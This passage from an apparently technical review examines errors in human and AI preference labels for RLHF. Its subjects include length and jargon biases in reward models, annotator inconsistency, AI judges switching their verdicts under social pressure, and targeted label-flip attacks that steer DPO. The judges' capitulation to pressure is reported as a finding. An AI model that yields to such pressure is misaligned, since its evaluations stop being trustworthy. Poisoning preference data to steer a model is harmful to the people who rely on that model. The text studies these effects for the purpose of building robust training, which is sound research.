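The reward models and the human majority chose different responses 39.4 percent of the time across all five features. But people preferred lists about as often as the models did, so the models' preference for structure is not an error when judged against the human majority. The models chose the response with jargon close to half the time, and they diverged from people only because people rejected the jargon in four pairs out of five. Random flips in the training labels might explain that near-even split, since enough noise makes a model's choices random. They would not explain why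 the models preferred the longer response 60.1 percent of the time when most people preferred the shorter one, although that rate is not far above one half on 100 prompts.

The agreement score in the last column counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so it cannot fall below 67 percent. Three raters choosing between the responses by coin toss would average 75 percent, or slightly less if some of them declared ties. The scores for length and sycophancy are no higher, so the majority vote on any single pair in those categories is weak evidence of which response is better. The overall human preference for shorter versions is more reliable because it pools all the pairs.

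Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the features in 2,500 pairs from the training data, whose labels they treat as human choices. When only one response was structured, it was the preferred response 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent when only one used jargon. A Bradley–Terry model with the feature as its only input would fit these shares with a bonus of 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon, compared with 1.5 for length in the running example. These are associations in uncontrolled pairs, and an answer that uses jargon may also come from a better-informed source.

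On the controlled pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn small imbalances in the training data into much stronger preferences.

The study is good evidence that reward models depart from people's preferences in a consistent direction, at least for length, jargon and vagueness. It is weaker evidence that the original annotators made errors. The annotators may have had different tastes from the people who voted on the controlled pairs, or the models may have exaggerated a harmless association. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that a feature is more noticeable when little else separates two responses, so the same person might penalise jargon in a controlled pair but overlook it in an ordinary one. They also trained the reward models on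 rewritten responses to reduce these biases, with partial success.

### Inconsistent annotators and judgments of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotation responses do not reflect a stable preference, not even a biased one. They analysed two datasets of 0-to-100 ratings: PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were.

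PRISM found 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. If the target is the annotator's own stable judgment, at least two of those three scores are errors. But nothing suggests that such errors favour a particular kind of response, so they look more like slips than systematic bias.

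In PluriHarms, the researchers identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. The same annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. These differences show that ratings are sensitive to wording, but they show error only if the single researcher who judged the prompts equivalent was right.

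To compare annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each theme, they divided the variance of an annotator's ratings by the variance of an equally large random sample of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across themes. The researchers took a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

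Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those in the less consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. In the simulation behind this figure, the researchers drew five annotators per prompt and counted ratings above 50 as harmful. Using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. These counts are hard to reconcile with the 18.6 percent figure, and the researchers do not explain how they lead to it.

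Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments rather than just scattering ratings around a common mean. The difference between the groups is real, but the measure of inconsistency does not use repeated ratings. Suppose one annotator scores every prompt about self-harm 95, while another gives a high score to a request for methods and a low score to a question about prevention. The second annotator would have a higher ratio and so count as less consistent, even though their judgments may be more careful.

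The study has no independent judgment of harm to compare verdicts against, so it uses consistency instead. The 18.6 percent therefore measures disagreement between groups of annotators, not the share of verdicts that were wrong. A consistency filter would not be neutral, because it would make the labels in this dataset stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say they do not know whether such a filter would improve a reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted an annotator's inconsistency, which varied more between harm themes than between people.

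### What standard accuracy misses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice when someone replaces your choice. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. Participants did not object to 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the swapped response as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

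The 91 percent is measured against each participant's own earlier choice, so it is not an error rate for labels. The swap took place after participants had chosen, and a real annotation task would have recorded their original choice. The result does show that a fluent justification is poor evidence that a label reflects a settled preference. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, but this shows disagreement rather than error, because neither group's choices had been checked against anything else.

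In a separate experiment, Wu measured how unstable labels might affect a reward model. He randomly reversed between 0 and 50 percent of the labels on 160,800 pairs from the same dataset, then trained two models on the pairs, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. He tested both models against the original labels on 8,552 pairs. The usual measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the response labelled as better. Wu also measured the reward margin, the average difference between the two rewards.

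Accuracy changed little while the margin shrank. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy but changed its preferred response on 11 percent of the test pairs. About 6 percent of pairs must therefore have changed from right to wrong and about 5 percent from wrong to right. Reversing 16.3 percent of labels halved the smaller model's margin, and reversing 32.6 percent halved the larger model's.

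Random flips alone explain most of this. A flip rate of ε multiplies the logit of a close pair by roughly 1 − 2ε, so the logit halves when ε is 25 percent. For a pair with an initial logit of 2.0, it halves at about 20 percent. Wu's results fall on either side of these values. Random flips at a rate below one half do not change which response is ahead, so a measure that only counts winners can miss most of the damage.

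The damage matters when a developer uses the rewards to select responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the one that each reward model scored highest, and then scored the selections with the model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the selected responses were no better than random ones, but the faulty reward model's scores for them rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

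Wu's models also relied more on length as more labels were flipped. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them reversed, although the flips had nothing to do with length. Noise may make subtle qualities harder to learn, while a simple feature such as length remains easy. This makes the stylistic biases that Bharadwaj and colleagues found harder to interpret, because a reward model's preference for long responses may partly come from random errors and doesn't prove that the evaluators' preference was equally strong.

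When Wu selectively reversed 30 percent of the labels, which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. Reversing the pairs with the smallest reward margins removed nearly everything the models had learned, while reversing those with the largest margins left most of it intact. The smaller model changed its preferred response on 40 percent of the test pairs in the first case and 23 percent in the second. Wu suggests that pairs with small margins contribute most to learning and that evaluators are most easily swayed on them. However, his evidence for the second point comes from AI judges, and he did not measure how sure his human participants were of their choices.

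All the flips in these experiments were artificial, so the experiments show how reward models respond to a given pattern of errors, not how often people make those errors. Wu also compared results against a dataset that had its own errors. If the original annotators shared a preference for long answers, the supposedly clean model would have learned that preference, and matching it would have raised the accuracy scores.

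### A hypothesis about the annotator's state

Annotators' judgments might also depend on their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who label distressing material under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If so, the errors would depend on both the annotator's state and the content. They would be large on prompts about grief or loneliness and almost absent on factual questions. Error here implicitly means a departure from what the same annotator would prefer without the strain.

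They have not measured this effect. They support it mainly with reports of psychological harm among content moderators, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses. They contribute a model of how such a bias would spread and a plan for detecting it.

Suppose that a fraction f of the labels come from strained annotators, and that strain raises their probability of choosing the validating response by δ. The observed probability then rises by f · δ. If f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, for example, an even preference becomes 0.53, which adds 0.12 to the fitted reward difference. Under a drift penalty of β = 0.1, this small addition would multiply the policy's odds of producing the validating response by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

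More labels would not remove this shift, even if the annotators worked independently, and shared working conditions would make it harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent annotators. These numbers are assumptions too, since nobody has measured the correlation for preference data.

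The most direct test would check whether annotators' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content, but only AI companies and their contractors have the records it requires. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose an audit of finished models with 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases. It would measure, for example, how early a response validates the user's feelings and how many of its sentences offer validation compared with how many offer practical advice. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B.

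The pilot can establish whether the measurements are reliable and whether emotional style varies with the type of prompt. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say, the pilot cannot show that annotators' strain caused any variation, because a company might deliberately train a warm style or the training data might differ in other ways. Stronger evidence would come from records of individual annotators over time, or from an experiment that varied their working conditions.

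### Biases of AI judges

Replacing human annotators with AI judges would avoid fatigue but not bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their controlled pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people did so in about 50 percent. The judges also disagreed strongly with the human majority on length and vagueness. If the human majority is the standard, these are systematic errors. Because the human raters agreed so little on sycophancy, the overall rate is better evidence of that bias than any single pair.

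AI judges can also be swayed by remarks that have nothing to do with the responses. Wu asked fifteen judges to choose a response and explain why, then told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33.0 percent of the time. Some of the nine apparently relied on their written explanations to reject it. When Wu asked for a choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

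Social pressure was far more effective. When Wu correctly stated a judge's choice but said that the other response was much better, the median judge switched 91.4 percent of the time. Wu measured switches from the judge's own first choice, so the result shows sensitivity to pressure but not which choice was right. A judge that labels each pair once, without any comment from the developer, would not face this problem. The judges in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

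Agreement between AI systems does not show whether they or the human labelers are right. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset preferred the response people had rejected in 26 percent of the pairs. They took the human labels as the target and described these cases as the model resisting alignment. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to label the same pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the human label on 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model had matched that label both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34 percent of the pairs where the reward model had contradicted it both times.

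Revel and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. If the annotators' labels are the target, the models share a bias. If a careful expert would side with GPT-4 Turbo, many of the human labels are wrong and the reward model has partly corrected them. The agreement rates are the same in both cases.

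## Experiments with noise-robust methods under structured errors

Most real comparisons have no known right answer, so researchers usually test noise-robust methods by corrupting some of a set of labels they treat as correct. This lets them hold the error rate fixed and change only which labels are wrong. Studies from 2026 did this with simulated robots, DPO and graded ratings, and the same error rate caused little damage in some experiments and complete failure in others.

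### A label filter on simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested RIME, the filter that drops or reverses labels with a high loss under the current reward model. Their evaluator is a short program that compares two recorded movements of a simulated robot and always picks the one with the higher true reward. RIME fits a reward model to these choices, and the robot learns to score well under that model. The researchers corrupted 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the labels and measured the robot's final return, the total true reward it collects in an episode.

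The main tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a standard set of simulated bodies. A two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped had to walk, and a HalfCheetah had to run. Each result is an average over five runs. Li and colleagues compared uniform noise, their name for random flips, with eight structured types:

- Distance noise flips labels on pairs of similar movements. A variant, VAE noise, measures similarity in a compressed representation that a neural network has learned.
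- Magnitude noise flips labels on pairs that differ greatly in how much force the joints apply.
- Margin noise flips the labels on which the current reward model is closest to undecided.
- Three hybrids combine margin noise with distance, VAE or magnitude noise.
- Adversarial noise flips the labels whose wrong version has the lowest loss, so that RIME is least likely to catch them.

At an error rate of 10 percent, RIME's average return was lower under structured noise than under uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons (83 percent). That share was 46 percent at an error rate of 20 percent, 75 percent at 30 percent, and 67 percent at 40 percent. On three robot-arm tasks from another collection, Meta-World, RIME's average return was lower under structured noise in all 15 comparisons at the 10 percent error rate.

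These counts overstate the strength of the result because a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. In Quadruped at 10 percent, the average return was 575 under uniform noise and 568 under magnitude noise. This counts as a case where structured noise was harder, even though the standard deviations across the five runs were 270 and 168. Even the largest gap in that group, between 575 and 326 for the distance hybrid, is about 1.7 standard errors. The drop from 83 to 46 percent between the two lowest error rates also suggests that chance affected many of the comparisons.

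The choice of mixture may also have affected the results for the magnitude hybrid. Li and colleagues tried several mixtures for each task and error rate, then used the one they call the optimum. This probably means the most harmful one. If so, the results overstate the harm a typical mixture would do.

Some differences are too large to dismiss. The table shows returns in HalfCheetah when 40 percent of the labels are wrong, with standard deviations after the ± sign. PEBBLE is a similar learning method with no mechanism for handling wrong labels.

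| Type of error | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 308.5 ± 102.1 | 233.8 ± 145.0 |
| Distance | 270.3 ± 161.3 | 231.0 ± 102.3 |
| VAE | 212.0 ± 106.6 | 238.6 ± 231.3 |
| Magnitude | 114.4 ± 68.2 | 134.6 ± 110.0 |
| Margin | 2.2 ± 5.2 | 188.3 ± 157.8 |
| Distance hybrid | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 280.1 ± 206.4 |
| VAE hybrid | 251.0 ± 150.2 | 344.2 ± 104.7 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 79.1 ± 73.0 | 56.2 ± 68.7 |

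RIME did somewhat better than PEBBLE under uniform noise. But under margin noise and the distance hybrid, the robot trained with RIME learned almost nothing, while the one trained with PEBBLE still learned to run.

RIME's use of the loss helps explain the failure. If the reward model gives each movement in a pair a probability of one half, either label has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so no loss threshold can separate right labels from wrong ones. Margin noise puts its errors on just these pairs. It also reverses every label on them, so more such labels would not help. Once the reward model has learned some of the wrong preferences, RIME may start to reverse correct labels that contradict them. Li and colleagues did not test whether these reversals caused the collapse.

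However, margin noise depends on the reward model in training, and the two methods train different reward models, so PEBBLE was not trained on exactly the same wrong labels. No human evaluator could produce this noise exactly, because doing so would require knowing how uncertain the model is at each moment.

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. They report that RIME was not the best of four methods in 94 percent of HalfCheetah cases, 63 percent of Walker cases and 56 percent of Quadruped cases. But if all four were equally good, each would not be the best in about 75 percent of cases, so RIME did better than that in Walker and Quadruped.

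RIME had a higher average return than PEBBLE in 54 of 84 combinations of task, structured noise and error rate (64 percent), compared with 8 of 12 (67 percent) under uniform noise. These counts exclude adversarial noise, which the researchers did not run with PEBBLE. RIME's advantage disappeared mainly in HalfCheetah, where it had the higher return in only 10 of the 28 structured comparisons. These experiments show that a filter can fail badly under structured errors, but not that it usually does worse than no filter.

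### When structured errors do less harm

Structured noise was sometimes much easier to handle than random flips. In Walker at an error rate of 40 percent, RIME's return was 360 under distance noise and 120 under uniform noise. Li and colleagues suggest that similar movements tend to have similar rewards, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. Random flips also affect pairs in which one movement is far better, and those errors distort the reward model more.

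Li and colleagues tested AI evaluators on CartPole, a task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. They asked models from the Qwen2.5-VL family, which process images as well as text, which of two pictures showed the pole more upright. The smallest model gave the wrong answer 45.8 percent of the time, yet the program trained with its answers still learned the task reasonably well and scored −201, where scores closer to zero are better. When the same share of answers was flipped at random, the program scored −2,237 and failed completely to learn the task. Most of the Qwen model's errors were on pairs of pictures in which the pole leaned at almost the same angle, so the reward model could still learn the goal from the clearer comparisons.

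A larger model from the same family was wrong only 7 percent of the time, but its labels led to a score of −158, compared with −22 for random flips at the same rate. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once, so the reversal may be due to chance. Errors in comparing similar items can also be harmful, because movements that look alike can still differ in the detail that determines success. In Hammer, a Meta-World task, 10 percent distance noise reduced RIME's return from 4,057 to 1,378, a much larger drop than variation between runs would explain.

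Magnitude noise was also easier than random flips at the 40 percent rate in all three Meta-World tasks, where the feature was how far the robot's hand moved. In Button Press, the return was 2,907 under magnitude noise and 1,238 under random flips. Li and colleagues propose that the errors became easier to find because they shared a visible feature. This is plausible if the reward model has already learned the right preference from other pairs, but not if the wrong labels were its main source of information about that feature.

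Knowing the kind of error can help. In Walker with distance noise, RIME consistently did better when the researchers removed the most similar pairs in proportion to the true error rate. This relies on what they call a strict assumption, that the developer knows similarity causes the errors.

Unlike systematic bias, most of these noise types do not favour a feature. Distance noise reverses the label on a similar pair regardless of which movement was better. Magnitude noise targets pairs with different joint forces, but it does not represent an evaluator who prefers forceful movements. Imitating the length-biased evaluator would require pushing labels towards one kind of movement, reversing some correct labels and strengthening others.

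The two can overlap, though. Suppose the more forceful movement is usually better in HalfCheetah. If an experimenter reverses every label on pairs with a large difference in force, most of the new labels will favour the gentler movement, and the reward model may learn a general preference for gentleness. This depends on how force relates to the true reward in each task. It could be one reason why magnitude noise was harmful in HalfCheetah but mild in Walker, although Li and colleagues did not examine this.

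### Robust DPO under targeted flips

Errors that all pull training in the same direction are a closer parallel to a shared bias. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied deliberate errors of this kind in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, where someone reverses labels to steer a model towards a chosen policy. The appendices compare several variants of DPO under targeted and random flips, with 30 percent of the labels wrong in both cases.

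The experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. A fixed language model turned each prompt and response into a list of 384 numbers, and the trained policy was a log-linear model on those numbers. Yang and colleagues first trained a policy with ordinary DPO on the original labels. They then measured how far each policy trained on corrupted labels was from that policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence over 100 possible responses to each of 5,000 held-out prompts. The divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical.

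Robust DPO, the correction that subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label, used the correct flip rate of 0.3. The table compares it with the alternatives. DR-DPO gives less weight to labels with a high loss. Regularized DPO penalizes moving away from the starting policy, while WDPO and KLDPO are designed for differences between the training data and the population that will use the model.

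| Method | Original labels | Random flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 1.066 |
| Regularized DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.130 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.107 |

Under random flips, robust DPO came about four times closer to the reference than ordinary DPO, as its theory predicts. Under targeted flips it ended up 3.7 times further away, even though the average error rate it assumed was exactly right in both cases. In a separate test with another set of non-random flips, robust DPO also did worse than ordinary DPO (0.304 against 0.155).

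The loss formula explains why a correct average rate is not enough. Let d be the reward difference that the policy currently assigns in favour of A. Under ordinary DPO, changing a label from A to B increases the loss by d, because

L(B) − L(A) = −log σ(−d) + log σ(d) = d

Under robust DPO, the same change increases the loss by d / (1 − 2ε), which is 2.5d at ε = 0.3, so each label has 2.5 times as much effect. If the errors all favor one direction, the correction also makes their combined effect 2.5 times as large, as it amplified the length bias in the earlier example.

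DR-DPO failed almost as badly. Like a label filter, it gives correct labels less influence once the policy has fitted the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues note that a correct label on a difficult comparison can also produce a high loss.

The three methods at the bottom of the table were much more stable, but under random flips they all did worse than making no correction. WDPO and KLDPO moved little under either kind of error, but they stayed about 0.1 away from the reference even when no labels were changed. A method that responds less to its labels is harder to mislead, but it also learns less from good ones.

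Yang and colleagues' defences remove or down-weight pairs whose reversal would have a large effect on training. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, these defences scored 0.335 and 0.320 under the targeted flips, worse than ordinary DPO. With the penalty, their scores improved to 0.118 and 0.123. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, since DPO with the penalty but without the defences scored 0.130.

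The targeted test is best read as a worst case, because people with a shared taste for long answers do not choose their errors to do the most damage to a particular training run. Yang and colleagues describe the 30 percent rate as a severe stress test. The targeted figures come from a single set of flips, while the random figures are averages over ten. The test measures distance from another policy rather than the quality of responses, and results for a log-linear model may not carry over to a full language model. Still, the comparison rules out a general claim that robust DPO protects against a given share of wrong labels, because the method helped under one arrangement of errors and made results much worse under another with the same share.

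### Shifted ratings that did almost no harm

An experiment with graded ratings seems to suggest the opposite. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on comparisons that also record how much better one response is. In HelpSteer2, the dataset used for this test, raters scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (the first response is much better), with 0 meaning that the two are about equal.

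Their model assigns each response a single reward and learns a set of thresholds, shared by all pairs, that divide reward differences into the seven levels. If s is the reward of the first response minus that of the second, the probability of a rating at or below a given level is σ(ζ − s), where ζ is the threshold at the top of that level. A larger reward difference makes a higher rating more likely, but the learned thresholds determine how large a difference separates "slightly better" from "better".

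Afsharrad and colleagues tested what they call systematic shift noise by moving between 25 and 100 percent of the ratings by one level. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs, average accuracy was 84.3 percent with the original ratings and between 80.8 and 84.6 percent with shifted ones. The model for which every rating was eligible to move scored highest. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, accuracy was 65.4 percent without shifts and between 64.7 and 67.3 percent with them. The changes are small and follow no clear trend, so they probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

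The word "systematic" is misleading here. Afsharrad and colleagues say the test represents annotators who consistently overestimate or underestimate the strength of a preference, but their procedure moves each selected rating up or down with equal probability. The shifts average to zero, like random errors in judging strength, except at the ends of the scale, where a rating cannot move any further out.

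The procedure also never reverses a stated winner. A rating of +1 can become 0 or +2, and −1 can become 0 or −2. Only ties gain a winner, chosen at random. Both benchmarks compare the rewards of two responses to see which is higher, and the altered ratings preserve most of that information. Afsharrad and colleagues found that predictions of preference strength on clean validation ratings also changed little, which is consistent with errors that mostly cancel out.

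A consistent shift could also be harmless if it affected every pair in the same way. Suppose a rater always exaggerates, so that "slightly better" becomes "better" and "better" becomes "much better". A model with learned thresholds can lower the reward difference needed for each rating and leave the rewards almost unchanged, which is an advantage over fixed thresholds.

A bias towards length shifts ratings in a direction that depends on which response is longer. Suppose a rater marks the longer response one level too high. If the first response is longer, a deserved rating of −1 becomes 0, 0 becomes +1, and +1 becomes +2. If the second response is longer, each rating moves down one level instead. A single set of thresholds cannot account for shifts in both directions, but the reward model can, by giving longer responses a bonus. With enough biased ratings, training would favour that solution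 and produce a reward model that predicts the ratings well but overvalues length.

Replacing ratings with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy more than shifting them did. RewardBench accuracy fell to 80.4 percent when 25 percent of the ratings were arbitrary, to 75.7 percent at 50 percent, and to 53.2 percent when all of them were. A model trained with half its ratings unrelated to the responses still performed far above chance.

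### The objection from massive label noise

That kind of resilience is the basis of a broader objection to worries about evaluator error, made in response to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. His *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors that can be described briefly. A system that learns to predict ratings very well will therefore learn the errors too, because a model that includes them predicts the ratings better than a model of what people really want. Yudkowsky adds that a powerful system that perfectly maximized such ratings would kill the people who gave them.

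The step about prediction holds because a flexible enough reward model, trained on enough data, reproduces the evaluators' actual choices, including their consistent errors. The clothing-photo experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that networks learn such errors in practice.

One reply is that human raters' errors should be manageable, because image classifiers can learn from data in which nearly all the labels are arbitrary. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on images with far more wrong labels than correct ones. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, and the network still identified more than 90 percent of the test digits. Accuracy also stayed high when the wrong labels favoured classes that are easy to confuse with the right one.

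The label counts help explain the digit result. A random label for a picture of a seven is "7" one time in ten. Of every 101 labels on sevens, one is the original and 100 are random, so about 11 (10.9 percent) are correct, while each of the nine wrong digits has about 10 (9.9 percent). With enough examples, a network can detect this small difference and predict the correct digit by choosing the most common label. The correct label also remained the most common one in the tests with confusable classes.

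Comparisons have only two possible labels, so the most common label is the one with a majority. If a dataset contained 100 coin-flip labels for every correct one, the better response would still win 51 of 101 labels on average. The error bound for robust DPO grows with 1 / (1 − 2ε), so a developer would need roughly 10,000 times as many comparisons to match the precision of clean labels. But more data would help, because the small majority favors the better response.

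A shared bias can remove that majority at a much lower error rate. With random errors, every pair would remain learnable in principle even at an error rate of nearly 50 percent. In the earlier example, the length-biased evaluator is wrong 21 percent of the time, and the model becomes more confidently wrong on a quarter of the pairs as the dataset grows.

The same would happen with digits. If most labellers read a seven with a bar through its stem as a four, a network trained on their labels would learn to call barred sevens fours. Rolnick and colleagues' experiments do not test this case, because the correct label is the most common one in every group of images.

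Their work establishes that learning does not necessarily fail when a large share of labels is wrong. An error rate of 20 or 40 percent in preference labels is therefore not enough to show that RLHF cannot work. The CartPole result supports this for comparisons, since learning succeeded with almost half the labels wrong when the errors fell mainly on close pairs. But neither result shows that a network can recover a preference that the labels consistently contradict.

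Networks may learn the true preference before they learn scattered errors, because the preference is easier to learn. This defense of the objection is weaker when evaluators favor length, which is far simpler to learn than accuracy or helpfulness. Wu's reward models relied on length more as the labels became noisier. Revel and colleagues studied a reward model that contradicted some of its training labels, but they did not show that those labels were mistaken.

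Yudkowsky's argument doesn't specify how large the errors are. If the better response's advantage is larger than the bias in most important choices, the learned reward may still rank the responses correctly, although it will get the size of the difference wrong. If developers train the policy hard against that reward, the policy may learn to produce the unusual responses for which the bias matters most. The regularity of human error supports his conclusion that a good predictor of ratings will reproduce the errors. His further claim that maximizing those ratings would be lethal depends on how powerful the system is, how strongly it optimizes and what the worst errors reward, none of which these experiments measure.

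## Why comparisons alone cannot separate bias from preference

The methods so far fail on the length-biased evaluator for different reasons, but no method can succeed using only that evaluator's comparisons. An unbiased evaluator with a different target preference would produce exactly the same comparisons.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose every response is either short or long, and call the extra reward for being long the length coefficient. In the padding world, extra length is worthless, so the target length coefficient is 0, but the evaluator adds 1.5 to the reward of every long response. In the detail world, long responses contain detail worth having, so the target length coefficient is 1.5, and the evaluator follows the target without bias.

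More generally, let r be a reward and b a bias, both functions of the prompt and the response. In the padding world the target reward is r, and the evaluator chooses according to r + b. In the detail world the target reward is itself r + b, and the evaluator chooses according to that. In both worlds,

P(A beats B | x) = σ([r(x, A) + b(x, A)] − [r(x, B) + b(x, B)])

In the earlier example, r scores the short response A 1.0 higher than the long response B, and the evaluator picks A with probability 0.378 in both worlds. In the padding world, A is better, so most labels favour the wrong response. In the detail world, B is better by 0.5, so the same labels accurately reflect the target preference.

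If the developer collects labels on the same pairs in both worlds, every possible set of labels also has the same probability in both, because that probability is a product of identical factors. A training method turns the labels into a reward model or a policy, so its outputs have the same distribution in both worlds too, even if the method uses random numbers. This is true for every loss, correction and filter, and for any number of labels. Choosing different pairs doesn't help, because the two evaluators have the same choice probabilities on every possible pair.

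Any estimate t of the target length coefficient must therefore be badly wrong in at least one world. Its error is |t − 0| in the padding world and |t − 1.5| in the detail world. These errors add up to at least 1.5, so the larger is at least 0.75. If the estimate varies from one dataset to the next, the same argument applies to its average error.

A method can keep its error to 0.75 in both worlds only by estimating the coefficient as 0.75 regardless of the labels. That estimate would put A ahead of B by 0.25, which ranks them correctly in the padding world but incorrectly in the detail world. An ordinary reward model instead learns a coefficient of 1.5, which is correct in the detail world and off by 1.5 in the padding world.

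These two worlds are only two of infinitely many, because any target coefficient and evaluator bonus that sum to 1.5 fit the labels equally well. For example, the target coefficient could be 3.0 with an evaluator who penalises length by 1.5. If a bias of up to 1.5 in either direction is possible, the target coefficient can be anywhere from 0 to 3.0, and the unavoidable worst-case error rises to 1.5. The uncorrected estimate of 1.5 is then the best answer by this worst-case standard, but only because it is the midpoint of the range.

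Comparisons still determine r + b, the target preference plus the bias, up to a constant for each prompt. If b depends only on length, it cancels when two responses are equally long, so comparisons between them reflect the target preference. But to use this, a developer must first assume that the bias depends only on length, and the comparisons do not show whether it does.

### What the proof requires

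The proof assumes little about the bias b, which can be any function of the prompt and the response, as long as the reward could contain the same function. It could be a bonus for confident tone that applies only to medical questions, or a complicated mixture of tone, length and formatting. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't rule b out, because the choices follow that model whether b is a bias or part of the true reward. Limiting the reward model's flexibility helps little unless the limit happens to exclude b. If a reward model can learn a bias as part of the reward, comparisons from the biased evaluator cannot show that it is a bias.

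Comparisons can still reveal some biases. Suppose an evaluator adds 0.4 to the reward of whichever response appears first. If two responses are otherwise tied, the first wins with probability 0.599, and swapping the order makes the other response the favourite. A reward that depends only on the prompt and the response cannot produce this reversal, so the developer can detect the bias by showing pairs in both orders.

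Random slips can also be detected from the comparisons. Suppose A is better than B by 2.0 and B is better than C by 2.0, so A is better than C by 4.0. If the evaluator presses the wrong button 20 percent of the time, the observed logits are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. Under the Bradley–Terry model without slips, the first two would add up to the third. A developer who trusts that model could therefore estimate the slip rate from enough comparisons. This doesn't work for an additive bias. If the evaluator adds 1.5 to A alone, the logits become 3.5, 2.0 and 5.5, and the first two still add up to the third.

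### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the bias

Held-out labels are a good test for overfitting, because a model that has memorised chance patterns in the training labels will predict new labels poorly. But if the held-out labels come from the same evaluator, their distribution is the same in the padding world and the detail world, so no score computed from them can distinguish the two.

The wrong model can also get the better score. In the earlier mix of pairs, r is 1.0 higher for the short response in a quarter of the pairs and 1.0 higher for the long response in the rest. One reward model has learned r, and another has learned r + b. The table shows how often each would agree with labels from the biased evaluator and with target labels in each world.

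| Reward model | Held-out labels | Target labels, padding world | Target labels, detail world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned r | 79% | 73% | 79% |
| Learned r + b | 85% | 62% | 85% |

A developer sees only the held-out column, where the model that learned r + b scores 6 percentage points higher. Choosing that model is right in the detail world but wrong in the padding world, where it agrees with the target 11 or 12 points less often than the rejected model. A larger held-out set only makes the developer more certain of the 6-point difference.

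Replacing accuracy with the logistic loss does not change the result. The logistic loss also takes account of the strength of preferences, but it still favours r + b in both worlds.

### Formal limits on classification

Theorists have proved related results for classification, where a method only has to predict the right label. For a comparison, that means picking the better response without estimating how much better it is.

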